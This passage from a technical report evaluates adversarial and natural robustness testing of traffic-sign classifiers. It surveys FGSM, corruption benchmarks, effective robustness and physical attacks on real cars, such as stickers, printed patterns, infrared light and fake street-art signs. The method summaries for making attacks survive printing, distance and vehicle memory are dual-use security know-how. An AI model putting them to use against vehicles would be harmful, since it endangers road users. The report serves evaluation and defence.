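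The error rate on images with realistic-looking damage does not predict how often the classifier will fail on real worn signs, because the damage patterns come from a search for errors. A high error rate shows that wear could mislead the classifier. Measuring how often it does requires photographs of worn signs collected without regard to the classifier's answers.

### Simulated snow and real snow

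*CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known set of traffic sign images under difficult conditions. It contains over two million images of 14 types of sign, cropped from Belgian road video and from scenes made with a game engine. The researchers used Adobe After Effects, a video-editing program, to add snow, rain, haze, shadow, dirt on the lens, blur, codec errors and other faults at five levels of severity, so the weather is synthetic even in the images from real roads.

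In the first experiment they trained on 7,292 unaltered real images. They then tested on 3,334 images for each of 12 conditions at each level, or 200,040 in all. The classifiers were simple even for 2017, and the largest was a network with two convolutional layers. Some of the results:

- Codec errors, which displace blocks of the picture, lowered accuracy by at least 30% for every method at the mildest level and at least 46% at the most severe.
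- Severe blur or over-exposure lowered it by at least 27%.
- Darkening cost a few per cent at most, because the preprocessing normalised brightness.
- Rain did most of its damage at the first level, where the simulated drops already covered much of the scene.

Temel and colleagues conclude that conditions do the most harm when they remove or misplace spatial detail. This finding is useful to engineers, and an FGSM test could not have produced it, because FGSM makes one kind of change and adjusts it to each classifier. The graded levels also show whether accuracy declines gradually or drops suddenly. At the highest levels, though, some labels are doubtful. Temel and colleagues note that a codec error can displace a sign so far that nobody could recognise it from the crop.

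Training on one simulated condition can improve accuracy in another. Adding game-engine images with every condition except haze to the training set raised the small network's accuracy in haze by 3.5%. The researchers attribute this to effects that the conditions share, because their simulated haze combines smoothing with changes in exposure and contrast. Adding corrupted copies of real photographs already in the training set lowered average accuracy by 0.45%.

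Later papers often describe these images as natural. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), which trains on 19,610 clear CURE-TSR images and tests on snow and rain at all five levels, calls the two effects "natural corruptions". *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that ordinary classifiers became much less accurate as CURE-TSR snow grew heavier, and took this as evidence that natural variation such as snowy weather threatens neural networks. The snow is a video effect, so the result is direct evidence about that effect rather than about snowy weather. Readers of such papers need to check how the images were made, whatever the condition is called.

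Both papers also study model-based training, in which a second network redraws each sign under varying conditions and the classifier learns from difficult versions. In the 2025 work, classifiers trained this way handled the snow better than ordinarily trained classifiers with access to the same data. The method works like adversarial training but searches over weather conditions instead of small pixel changes. A test set built by such a search would depend on the classifier, as an FGSM set does, so the failure rate on it would no longer estimate how often ordinary snow causes errors.

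Real weather does not always increase errors, as FGSM perturbations are designed to do. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a complete detection and tracking system on driving data from more than 60 countries. The system missed 0.52% of signs in clear weather, 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.27% in heavy snow.

These figures do not show that snow makes signs easier to read. They count signs the system missed, not signs it labelled wrongly. Most of the dataset is clear-weather driving, and the snowy drives may have taken place on different roads with different signs. Slower driving in snow may also have helped, since the paper attributes better results in cities to lower speeds, which keep each sign in view for more frames. Adding simulated snow to a fixed set of crops holds the roads, signs and driving speed constant, which is good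 for isolating the effect of flakes on a picture but poor for predicting a system's error rate in winter.

### Effective robustness

A more accurate classifier usually does better on shifted images too, which makes it hard to tell whether a training method has improved robustness or only accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two models:

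| | Standard test set | Shifted test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

Model B scores higher on the shifted images but loses nearly three times as much. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues compare each model with the score that its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. They define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

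Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set, and β is a trend line fitted to ordinary models, which gives the usual shifted accuracy for any standard accuracy. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard set usually score 68% on the shifted set, and those that score 90% usually score 80%. Model A, with 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted set, then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = +7 points. Model B, with 90% on the standard set and 76% on the shifted set, has an effective robustness of 76 − 80 = −4 points.

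A training method could raise this number while making the model worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a modified model f′ with the original f on the shifted images:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

The two measures are for judging methods, and a useful method should make both positive. Someone choosing which of the two finished models to install in cars that will encounter the shifted images should compare their acc₂ instead, and would narrowly prefer Model B.

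### What 204 ImageNet models showed in 2020

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The natural shifts used only unmodified images. They included ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that reproduces the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. The synthetic tests included 38 kinds of corruption, as well as PGD attacks with budgets of 0.5 and 2 grey levels.

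Robustness to the synthetic tests transferred little or not at all to the natural ones. Among models outside the ordinary group, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. For PGD attacks it was −0.05, so a model's resistance to these attacks was practically no help in predicting how it would handle new photographs. Taori and colleagues did not use FGSM, but it is a weaker attack of the same kind and is unlikely to be a better predictor.

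Robustness to blur or brightness changes correlated more strongly with robustness to newly collected datasets than robustness to most other corruptions did. But training on blurred or brightened images did not give models much effective robustness on those datasets.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. The best case reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. These models are old, but the traffic-sign results fit the same pattern, with networks trained on data from more countries or on huge image collections performing best on unfamiliar signs.

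The main exception is video, which is how a car's camera captures signs. In two of the tests, a model gets credit for a frame only if it correctly labels every frame from ten before to ten after. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ slightly and the test scores the model on the worst of them, much as an attack does.

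Yet adversarially trained ResNet50 models had negative relative robustness, scoring on average 8.5 and 0.7 points below the ordinary ResNet50 on the same worst-frame tests. Suppose an ordinary network gets 70% of single frames right and 55% in the worst-frame test, and adversarial training lowers these to 56% and 46.5%. If ordinary models with 56% on single frames usually get 39.8% in the worst-frame test, the new network has an effective robustness of +6.7 points and a relative robustness of −8.5. Its answers are steadier from frame to frame than its single-frame accuracy would predict, but it still misclassifies more objects than the ordinary network.

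Taori and colleagues also tested ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. The photographs are natural, but their selection depends on a model, and the set quickly becomes easier as models improve. Among networks more accurate than that ResNet-50, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A manufacturer that collects the signs its current classifier misreads builds the same kind of set. These photographs are valuable for finding faults, but a classifier's error rate on them does not estimate its error rate on the road, and a large improvement may mean only that the new classifier makes different mistakes.

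Taori and colleagues stress that adversarial examples are a security problem whether or not they predict natural errors.

### The trade-off in a newer benchmark

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, a benchmark that appeared in a journal in 2025, tested 55 networks on attacks and on natural and synthetic shifts. They concluded that a given network design faces a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness. Their tables also allow a comparison that controls for accuracy. Adversarial training lowered ResNet101's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs to a level between those of two older networks, VGG13 and VGG16:

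| Network and training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, ordinary | 69.6% | 57.3% | 10.4% | 25.5% |
| ResNet101, adversarial | 70.4% | 57.7% | 11.8% | 42.9% |
| VGG16, ordinary | 71.4% | 58.6% | 12.5% | 27.0% |
| ResNet101, ordinary | 77.3% | 65.7% | 19.1% | 38.7% |

On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the adversarially trained network scored about as well as ordinary networks of the same accuracy, so by this rough comparison its effective robustness was near zero. Its relative robustness was −8.0 and −7.3 points, respectively. It did resist attack, with 42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, but the months of work that such a result can take would not have improved its accuracy on either natural shift.

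ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of familiar objects, gave the opposite result. The adversarially trained network beat VGG13 by 17.4 points, VGG16 by 15.9 and the ordinary ResNet101 by 4.2 on this dataset. Liu and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape, which survives a change of style but does not help with unusual viewpoints or objects. By analogy, adversarial training might help with a faded sign whose outline is intact and do little for one seen from a sharp angle, but this guess needs testing on photographs of such signs before anyone relies on it.

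ViT-B, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, is also an exception to the trade-off. Adversarial training lowered its ordinary accuracy by 2.4 points but raised its average over all ten test sets from 35.8 to 39.1, while ResNet50's average fell from 34.1 to 30.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacked images gave ViT useful extra variety. Ordinary training on a much larger image collection raised the average far more, from 35.4 to 57.4 for the larger ViT-L.

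Comparing networks of different designs can hide the trade-off. Of two adversarially trained networks, ConvNextL scored higher than ResNet50 both under FGSM (63.9% against 44.5%) and on ObjectNet (17.7% against 9.1%). ConvNextL being a better network overall is a simpler explanation for this than FGSM accuracy predicting performance on natural images. Without adversarial training, ConvNextL scored even higher on ObjectNet, at 27.1%.

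### When adversarial training leans on the background

Adversarial training could harm performance on new roads by making a network rely more on features that only happen to correlate with the label. Suppose most "speed limit 30" signs in the training data stand in front of buildings and most "speed limit 80" signs in front of fields. The digits are the core feature, and the background is a spurious one. A network that uses the background will do well on similar roads but misread a "30" in open country.

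Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked out when adversarial training increases a linear model's reliance on spurious features. If the attack is limited in Euclidean length, the total change must be divided among the features, so a model becomes more robust by relying on more of them, including spurious ones. Under a max-norm limit, as in FGSM, the attack can change every feature by the full ε, so this defence fails. Max-norm training increases reliance on a spurious feature only when that feature varies on a larger scale than the core one. For example, backgrounds that differ by 100 grey levels remain distinguishable after a change of 8, which could blur the strokes of a small, distant digit.

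In tests on five image datasets, twenty adversarially trained networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, especially after adversarial training that limited the Euclidean length of the perturbations.

A theoretical paper from January 2026 found conditions in which the effect reverses. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, trained a linear classifier, altered its training data with a single FGSM-style step, and trained a second classifier on the result. They then tested both on data in which the spurious feature no longer went with the label. Two quantities determined whether the altered data helped:

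- **Strength of the bias**, ζ, is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At ζ = 0.5 it carries no information, and at 0.95 it is right 95% of the time.
- **Separability**, m, measures how easily a classifier can tell the two classes apart from one feature alone. It is the squared distance between a class's average and the midpoint, scaled by the spread of the data.

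With moderate bias, max-norm perturbations improved accuracy on the new data over a wide range of separabilities. With severe bias, they helped if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one and hurt if it was harder. In the speed-limit example, FGSM training would therefore be riskiest when nearly every "30" has buildings behind it and the crops are too small for the digits to stand out.

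The analysis uses linear classifiers and artificial data with two features. According to the paper, separability is hard to measure in real images, so a test team can't calculate in advance which case applies. The team can test for the effect by photographing signs against backgrounds unusual for their type and comparing the network's accuracy on these photos before and after adversarial training.

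### Medical images in 2026

The strongest recent result in favour of adversarial training comes from medicine. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, trained networks on five sets of medical pictures, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training at ε = 4/255. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which give every class equal weight:

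| Images | Training | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training lowered scores by 10 to 12 points on ordinary images and raised them by 21 to 33 points on corrupted ones. It helped with corrupted images on four of the five datasets, all but the chest X-rays for pneumonia.

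Mouton and colleagues attribute the result to non-robust features, faint patterns that help a network classify images but that a small attack can reverse. They repeated the experiment in which a network learns only from apparently mislabelled adversarial images. It reached 59.24% accuracy on ordinary tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, so the patterns carry information about tissue type. On corrupted images, networks trained this way did only slightly better than chance on most datasets. These patterns improve a network's accuracy in the laboratory, but that gain disappears when blur or compression removes them.

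Mouton and colleagues note that their corruptions were synthetic and recommend repeating the test on independently collected images. They did not train the ordinary networks on blurred or noisy pictures, a simple remedy that might have narrowed the gap. The result does not hold for synthetic corruptions in general. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, adversarial training lowered ResNet50's score on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 23.3 to 15.3 (higher is better).

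The small images may explain part of the difference, since blur removes a larger share of the detail from a 32-pixel image. Traffic-sign crops are often that small, so sign classifiers could behave more like the medical networks than the ImageNet ones, but neither study tested signs.

### Choosing test data by the question

Test images should come from the same process that will produce the images in the hazard under study. Testers therefore need photographs when the hazard is a change in weather or a border crossing, and images generated by an attack when it is someone searching for inputs the classifier gets wrong.

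| Question | Test data |
|---|---|
| How often will the classifier misread signs on its intended roads? | A random sample of signs from those roads, counting each physical sign once |
| Will it work in another country, in winter or with a new camera? | Photographs from that country, season or camera, kept out of training |
| Which conditions lower accuracy, and at what severity? | Synthetic corruptions at several levels, then real photographs of the worst conditions |
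| Can a small, deliberate pixel change cause an error? | FGSM as a first screen, then PGD and AutoAttack |
| Did a new training method improve robustness or only accuracy? | Standard and shifted test sets, run on the new model, its original version and several ordinary models |

A team that runs several of these tests should report the scores separately instead of averaging them. Suppose one classifier scores 97% on field photographs and 10% on FGSM images, while another scores 94% and 40%. The second has the higher average, 67% compared with 53.5%, but it would misread twice as many signs on an ordinary drive.

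## From altered pixels to signs on the road

An FGSM test changes the pixel values that a classifier receives. Someone who wants a passing car to misread a stop sign usually cannot access those values, but can change the sign, its surroundings or the light that falls on it. The car then films the result many times as it approaches. A digital FGSM failure proves that the classifier misclassifies an image very similar to one particular crop. Whether anyone can trigger such an error on a road depends on how the viewing conditions, the camera and the image processing turn the altered scene into pixel values.

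### What a perturbation has to survive

An attacker who could edit the camera feed could replace the whole picture, so they would have no reason to keep the changes small. A more plausible attacker alters the object itself. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), which introduced LISA-CNN, lists most of the obstacles below. The others, the detector and the repeated frames, come from how a vehicle processes video.

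| Obstacle | Effect on an FGSM perturbation |
|---|---|
| Background | FGSM also alters the pixels around the sign, which the attacker does not control |
| Printing | Printers cannot reproduce some colours and shift others |
| Camera | The sensor may not register a change of a few grey levels |
| Distance and angle | The pattern shrinks, stretches and no longer lines up with the pixels |
| Lighting | Sun, shade and headlights change every pixel value |
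| Detector | It has to find the sign first, and its crop may be a few pixels off |
| Repeated frames | One printed pattern has to work in many different pictures |

Distance weakens a printed FGSM pattern because a camera blends fine detail. Suppose an attacker prints a pattern of 32 × 32 cells on a stop sign. When the sign fills 32 × 32 pixels in the camera image, each cell falls on one pixel. At twice the distance, the sign fills 16 × 16 pixels, and each pixel blends four cells. If FGSM raised two of those cells by 8 grey levels and lowered the other two by 8, the changes cancel.

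An FGSM test on GTSRB calculates a new perturbation for each of the 30 images of a physical sign, but a pattern printed on a sign stays the same throughout the car's approach. An attack success rate of 80% over the images therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could fool the car on 80% of approaches.

### Printed FGSM images in 2016

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested whether altered images still fool a network after printing. They altered ImageNet photographs to attack an Inception v3 network, printed the results on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a phone. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and extract the images. For each attack and limit on pixel changes, they chose 102 images at random.

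In "Adversarial examples in the physical world," Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after they are printed and photographed. A low rate means that most of the images still fool the network.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
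| Basic iterative method | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps toward the least likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

At ε = 16 grey levels, accuracy on FGSM images was 36.3% in digital form and 36.4% in photographs of the prints, so printing hardly weakened the attack. Accuracy on photographs of the unaltered images was 79.8%. Taking repeated steps toward the least likely class was the strongest attack in digital form, leaving only 1.0% accuracy, but the weakest in the photographs, where accuracy was 60.0%.

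Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the iterative perturbations. Unlike FGSM, an iterative attack often changes pixels by less than the full ε and relies on exact combinations of small changes, which a printer and camera disturb. A second experiment supports this explanation. It used only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence, which should favour the attacker. FGSM's destruction rate at ε = 16 fell to 5.1%, but the basic iterative method's rose to 60.0%, apparently because the network's confidence in those images depended on details that did not survive printing and photographing.

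They also made simple changes to the images in software. Adjusting brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative images at ε = 16. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% or 90% of the images from the iterative attacks.

The photographs were all taken indoors, with the camera pointing almost straight at a flat page. Each rate is also based on far fewer than 102 images, because it counts only images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. At small budgets, little of the attack's effect remained after the images were photographed. With ε = 2, accuracy was 54.5% on the photographed FGSM images and 65.7% on the photographed originals.

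In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50, a colour laser printer and six photographs. At ε = 8, FGSM and PGD each fooled the network on all six digital images. After printing, the network classified three of the six correctly under each attack, so this small test did not reproduce FGSM's advantage.

They then included the printer and camera in the attack by printing the image at every step, photographing it and calculating the loss from the photograph. To calculate the gradient, they assumed that the printer and camera left the image unchanged. This works for attacks that use only the gradient's sign, because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, even if by a different amount. PGD then fooled the network on all six printed images at ε = 4, and FGSM did so at ε =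 16. A small perturbation can therefore survive printing if the attacker can test printed versions with the same equipment. The experiment took 113 printouts, and the pages were flat and stationary.

### The dispute over stop signs

On the road, the camera also moves. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a perturbation fools a network only from a narrow range of distances, so a moving car will recognise the sign in most frames. They photographed stop signs from a car and altered the images with FGSM and stronger attacks, setting ε to 51 grey levels to give the attacks the best chance of succeeding. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres away.

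They computed some perturbations on the YOLO detector and others on a VGG16 sign classifier. According to the paper they scored all the photographs with YOLO, which would make the last three rows a transfer attack:

| Network used to compute the attack | Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| YOLO | FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| YOLO | Iterative | 29% | 27% |
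| VGG16 | Unaltered | 67% | 30% |
| VGG16 | FGSM | 47% | 7% |
| VGG16 | Iterative | 40% | 20% |

The iterative attack on YOLO worked at half a metre and had no visible effect at a metre and a half. But YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so an attack could not lower the rate much further. The VGG16 results also complicate the argument, since FGSM did more damage from further away. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarser patterns produced by attacking the classifier. With 30 signs in that test, 7% is two signs and 30% is nine.

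They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one drive it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They concluded that a simple majority vote over recent frames would keep the car safe. They acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was poorly focused, because it lowered all the detector's outputs instead of just those for stop signs. None of the attacks had allowed for changes in distance.

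Eykholt and colleagues trained perturbations on many photographs of a stop sign from different distances and angles, then tested them on two classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Black and white stickers made LISA-CNN read a real stop sign as "speed limit 45" in all 15 laboratory photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In video from a car driving at up to 20 miles per hour, LISA-CNN made the same error in 84.8% of sampled frames, so a majority vote over those frames would have chosen the wrong sign. On GTSRB-CNN, stickers succeeded in 80% of laboratory photographs and 87.5% of frames.

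The conditions also favored the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the networks and cropped every frame by hand, so no detector had to find the sign. With random crops, the stickers produced the chosen wrong label about 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The network's confidence in "speed limit 45" was modest in the laboratory, between 0.37 and 0.79.

The two results are compatible, since one group showed that ordinary digital attacks rarely fool a detector in a moving car, and the other showed that an attack designed for changing views can fool a classifier. That left open whether a physical attack could reliably fool a detector. Within months, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, produced physical objects that fooled both YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, though they needed large perturbations. All three had worked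 on the earlier paper that found little cause for worry.

### How stickers differ from FGSM

The method behind the stickers, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for the change δ that minimises

λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)

M is a mask that is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, so the first term keeps the change small within the stickers. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the loss for the chosen wrong label, y*, averaged over photographs xᵢ taken from different positions. Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match each photograph.

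| | FGSM | RP2 stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Area changed | The whole crop, including background | A few patches on the sign |
| Limit on each pixel | ε | None, only a penalty on the total change |
| Pictures the change has to fool | One | Many, from different positions |
| Steps | One | Many |
| Usual aim | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label |
| Appearance | Faint or invisible noise | Visible, disguised as graffiti |

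A classifier's score on one of these attacks is therefore weak evidence about its score on the other. A black sticker on a white letter changes pixel values by 200 or more, which is far outside an FGSM budget of 8 grey levels.

A tester can make FGSM a little more realistic by using one pattern for a car's whole approach to a sign. The tester aligns all the crops of one physical sign, adds their loss gradients at each point on its face, and then raises values by a fixed amount where the sum is positive and lowers them by the same amount where it is negative. If the loss gradient for a value is 0.02 in a near frame and −0.03 in a far one, the sum is −0.01, so the attack lowers the value, even though this reduces the loss in the near frame. The score is the share of physical signs whose final label is wrong. This test needs footage that shows which frames belong to the same sign, which the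 GTSRB test set doesn't provide. It also leaves out printing and lighting, so it can complement a printed test but not replace one.

### Tests on production cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Working at Harman, a car electronics supplier, they used their own networks to make about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs. They displayed these on a television in front of a camera and kept about 100 that fooled a different classifier in more than 90% of views. They then printed some of those and drove a production car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

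About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, usually on almost every lap. These signs had already passed a long selection process, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an untested sign would work. It includes cases in which the recognition system froze for about a minute, but not those in which the car ignored the sign.

One car may not be representative of others. In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine tested four recent car models from leading brands. They used three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which other researchers had shown to transfer between networks in the physical world. All three use printed patterns to stop a detector from recognising a sign. The team computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and attached the printed patterns to stop signs and 25 mph signs. One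 car could recognise both types of sign and the other three only one each, which made five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, this gave 30 combinations, and the team tested each one three times.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the three attacks had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%.

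| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two of the six attacks on one car's stop-sign function succeeded, and these were the only successes. The same car read speed-limit signs correctly in every test. The attack with the best published record did not fool any of the cars, so success on research networks did not predict success on these cars.

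The 51.6% average comes from individual frames, while the 6.67% average is the share of combinations in which the car failed to display the sign at all. The team drove at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands. None of the attacks was FGSM. Because FGSM doesn't account for distance or printing, it should do no better than these attacks, which did.

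### Why memory hinders hiding and helps faking

Wang and colleagues suspect that memory explains part of the gap. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute, and drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign's position in memory until they had passed it.

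To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To fake a sign, it has to work only once. Divide the approach into m stretches, each as long as the distance the car covers while memorising a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. Then

hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

faking = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Suppose an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, so its average over all frames is 50%. If each half is one stretch, hiding a sign succeeds 0 × 1 = 0% of the time, because the car has already stored the sign in the first half. Faking one succeeds 1 − (1 × 0) = 100% of the time. With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, hiding works 3% of the time and faking 97%.

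In white-box attacks on research detectors, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames, but its success rate under the formula was 6.6% of approaches. SIB's separate versions for hiding and faking signs scored 45.1% and 87.6% under the formula.

The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but a pattern that hides a sign at 30 metres in a given light probably also works at 20 metres, so the true hiding rate should be higher than the product. Memory cannot fully explain the 28 failures, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the one car that the attacks fooled had it.

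### Physical attacks since 2025

The best recent result against real cars is a faking attack, which is consistent with the memory argument. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that look like street art to people and like a traffic sign to a detector. They drove two commercial cars past the pictures ten times per scenario, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of runs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought such a picture contained a real sign.

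Ma and colleagues also ran a driving simulator, in which their picture made the car stop in all ten trials. Rival pictures never made it stop, because the detector recognised them only at close range. A fake sign therefore has to fool the detector early enough for the car to react. The team tested only two cars and two kinds of sign, on a sunny afternoon. Their pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, since they do not start from a real sign.

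Other groups have looked for less noticeable ways to alter real signs. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) put patches around the edges of signs, away from the numbers and symbols that drivers look at, and reported success rates of up to 90% against sign classifiers. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used near-infrared light and reported high success rates against 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. This light can change the camera's picture a great deal while staying invisible to a driver, so ε is a poor measure of how noticeable an attack is.

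Defences have improved in small tests. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two printed bars covered about 19% of a real "speed limit 35" sign. Four ordinary networks, each tested at four distances of less than five metres, read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, while versions trained with the paper's defence did so in 12. The researchers had computed the bars using other models, so the result does not show how well the defence would work against a white-box attack.

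A wrong label may also have no effect on how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites tests in which attacks made a component miss more than 70% of its targets but did not affect a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. But it also cites a case in which patches on the road surface steered a car out of its lane before a driver could have reacted.

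### Would a real attacker bother with small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned whether small pixel changes belong in security research. More than fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that such an attacker would want to attack and found no convincing case.

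The stop sign was their main example. Someone who wants cars to miss it can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works from every angle, in any light, and without any knowledge of machine learning. A self-driving car has to cope with missing and false signs anyway, because wind blows signs over, some junctions lack the signs they should have, and shops sell T-shirts with speed limits on them. They doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists invisible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

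Gilmer and colleagues added that defences against small changes do not carry over to other attacks. The handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD had withstood many attempts to break it with changes no larger than those used in training. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Gilmer's team altered only the background, leaving the digit readable. Drawing a random line across the picture also fooled the network, typically within six tries and without access to the weights.

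The physical attacks since then mostly fit this criticism. They used stickers, fake signs and infrared light, none of which resembles a change of 8 grey levels per pixel. The argument about knocking signs over is weaker against attacks that fake a sign. An attacker could put up a convincing false sign, but other drivers would see it too, whereas most people in the survey did not mistake the street art for a sign.

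Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of it and used FGSM to explain why. FGSM produces a single altered image near each photograph, a vanishingly small part of image space, yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it. In Goodfellow's view, the share of image space that errors occupy matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. In a footnote, he also defended the study of small perturbations as basic research that exposes the shortcomings of deep networks and may later help with more realistic threats.

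This is a good defence of FGSM as a diagnostic test. An FGSM error shows that the classifier's answer depends on something other than what a person reads on the sign, and that its gradient can be used to find this weakness directly. RP2 uses the same kind of gradient but also accounts for printing and viewpoint. FGSM does not simulate an attack on a car, however, and Goodfellow did not claim that it did.

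Goodfellow also argued that developers should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker according to how often they expect one. If p is the share of images that someone attacks, expected accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy

Of the two CIFAR-10 networks from *PRBench*, the ordinary one scored 94.85% on clean images and 0% under PGD, and the adversarially trained one scored 83.83% and 49.46%. The adversarially trained network has the higher expected accuracy only if p, the share of images that are attacked, is above 11.02 / (11.02 + 49.46), or about 18%. No road has attackers altering nearly one sign in five. A manufacturer could still prefer the adversarially trained network if a successful attack would do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, but it would have to justify the choice with evidence about attacks that work on real signs.

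## What FGSM results can support in a safety case

A safety case is a manufacturer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. For a self-driving vehicle, the argument starts with a claim about the vehicle, such as how rarely it misses a stop sign, and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by a test, an analysis or a proof. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists robustness evaluations among the new kinds of evidence that machine-learning components need. An FGSM test is one such evaluation. It can provide strong evidence that a classifier fails, but passing it is only weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

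### What one image can prove

The claim that a classifier f is robust on an image x covers every image within the perturbation budget:

f(x + δ) = y, for every change δ that moves no pixel value by more than ε

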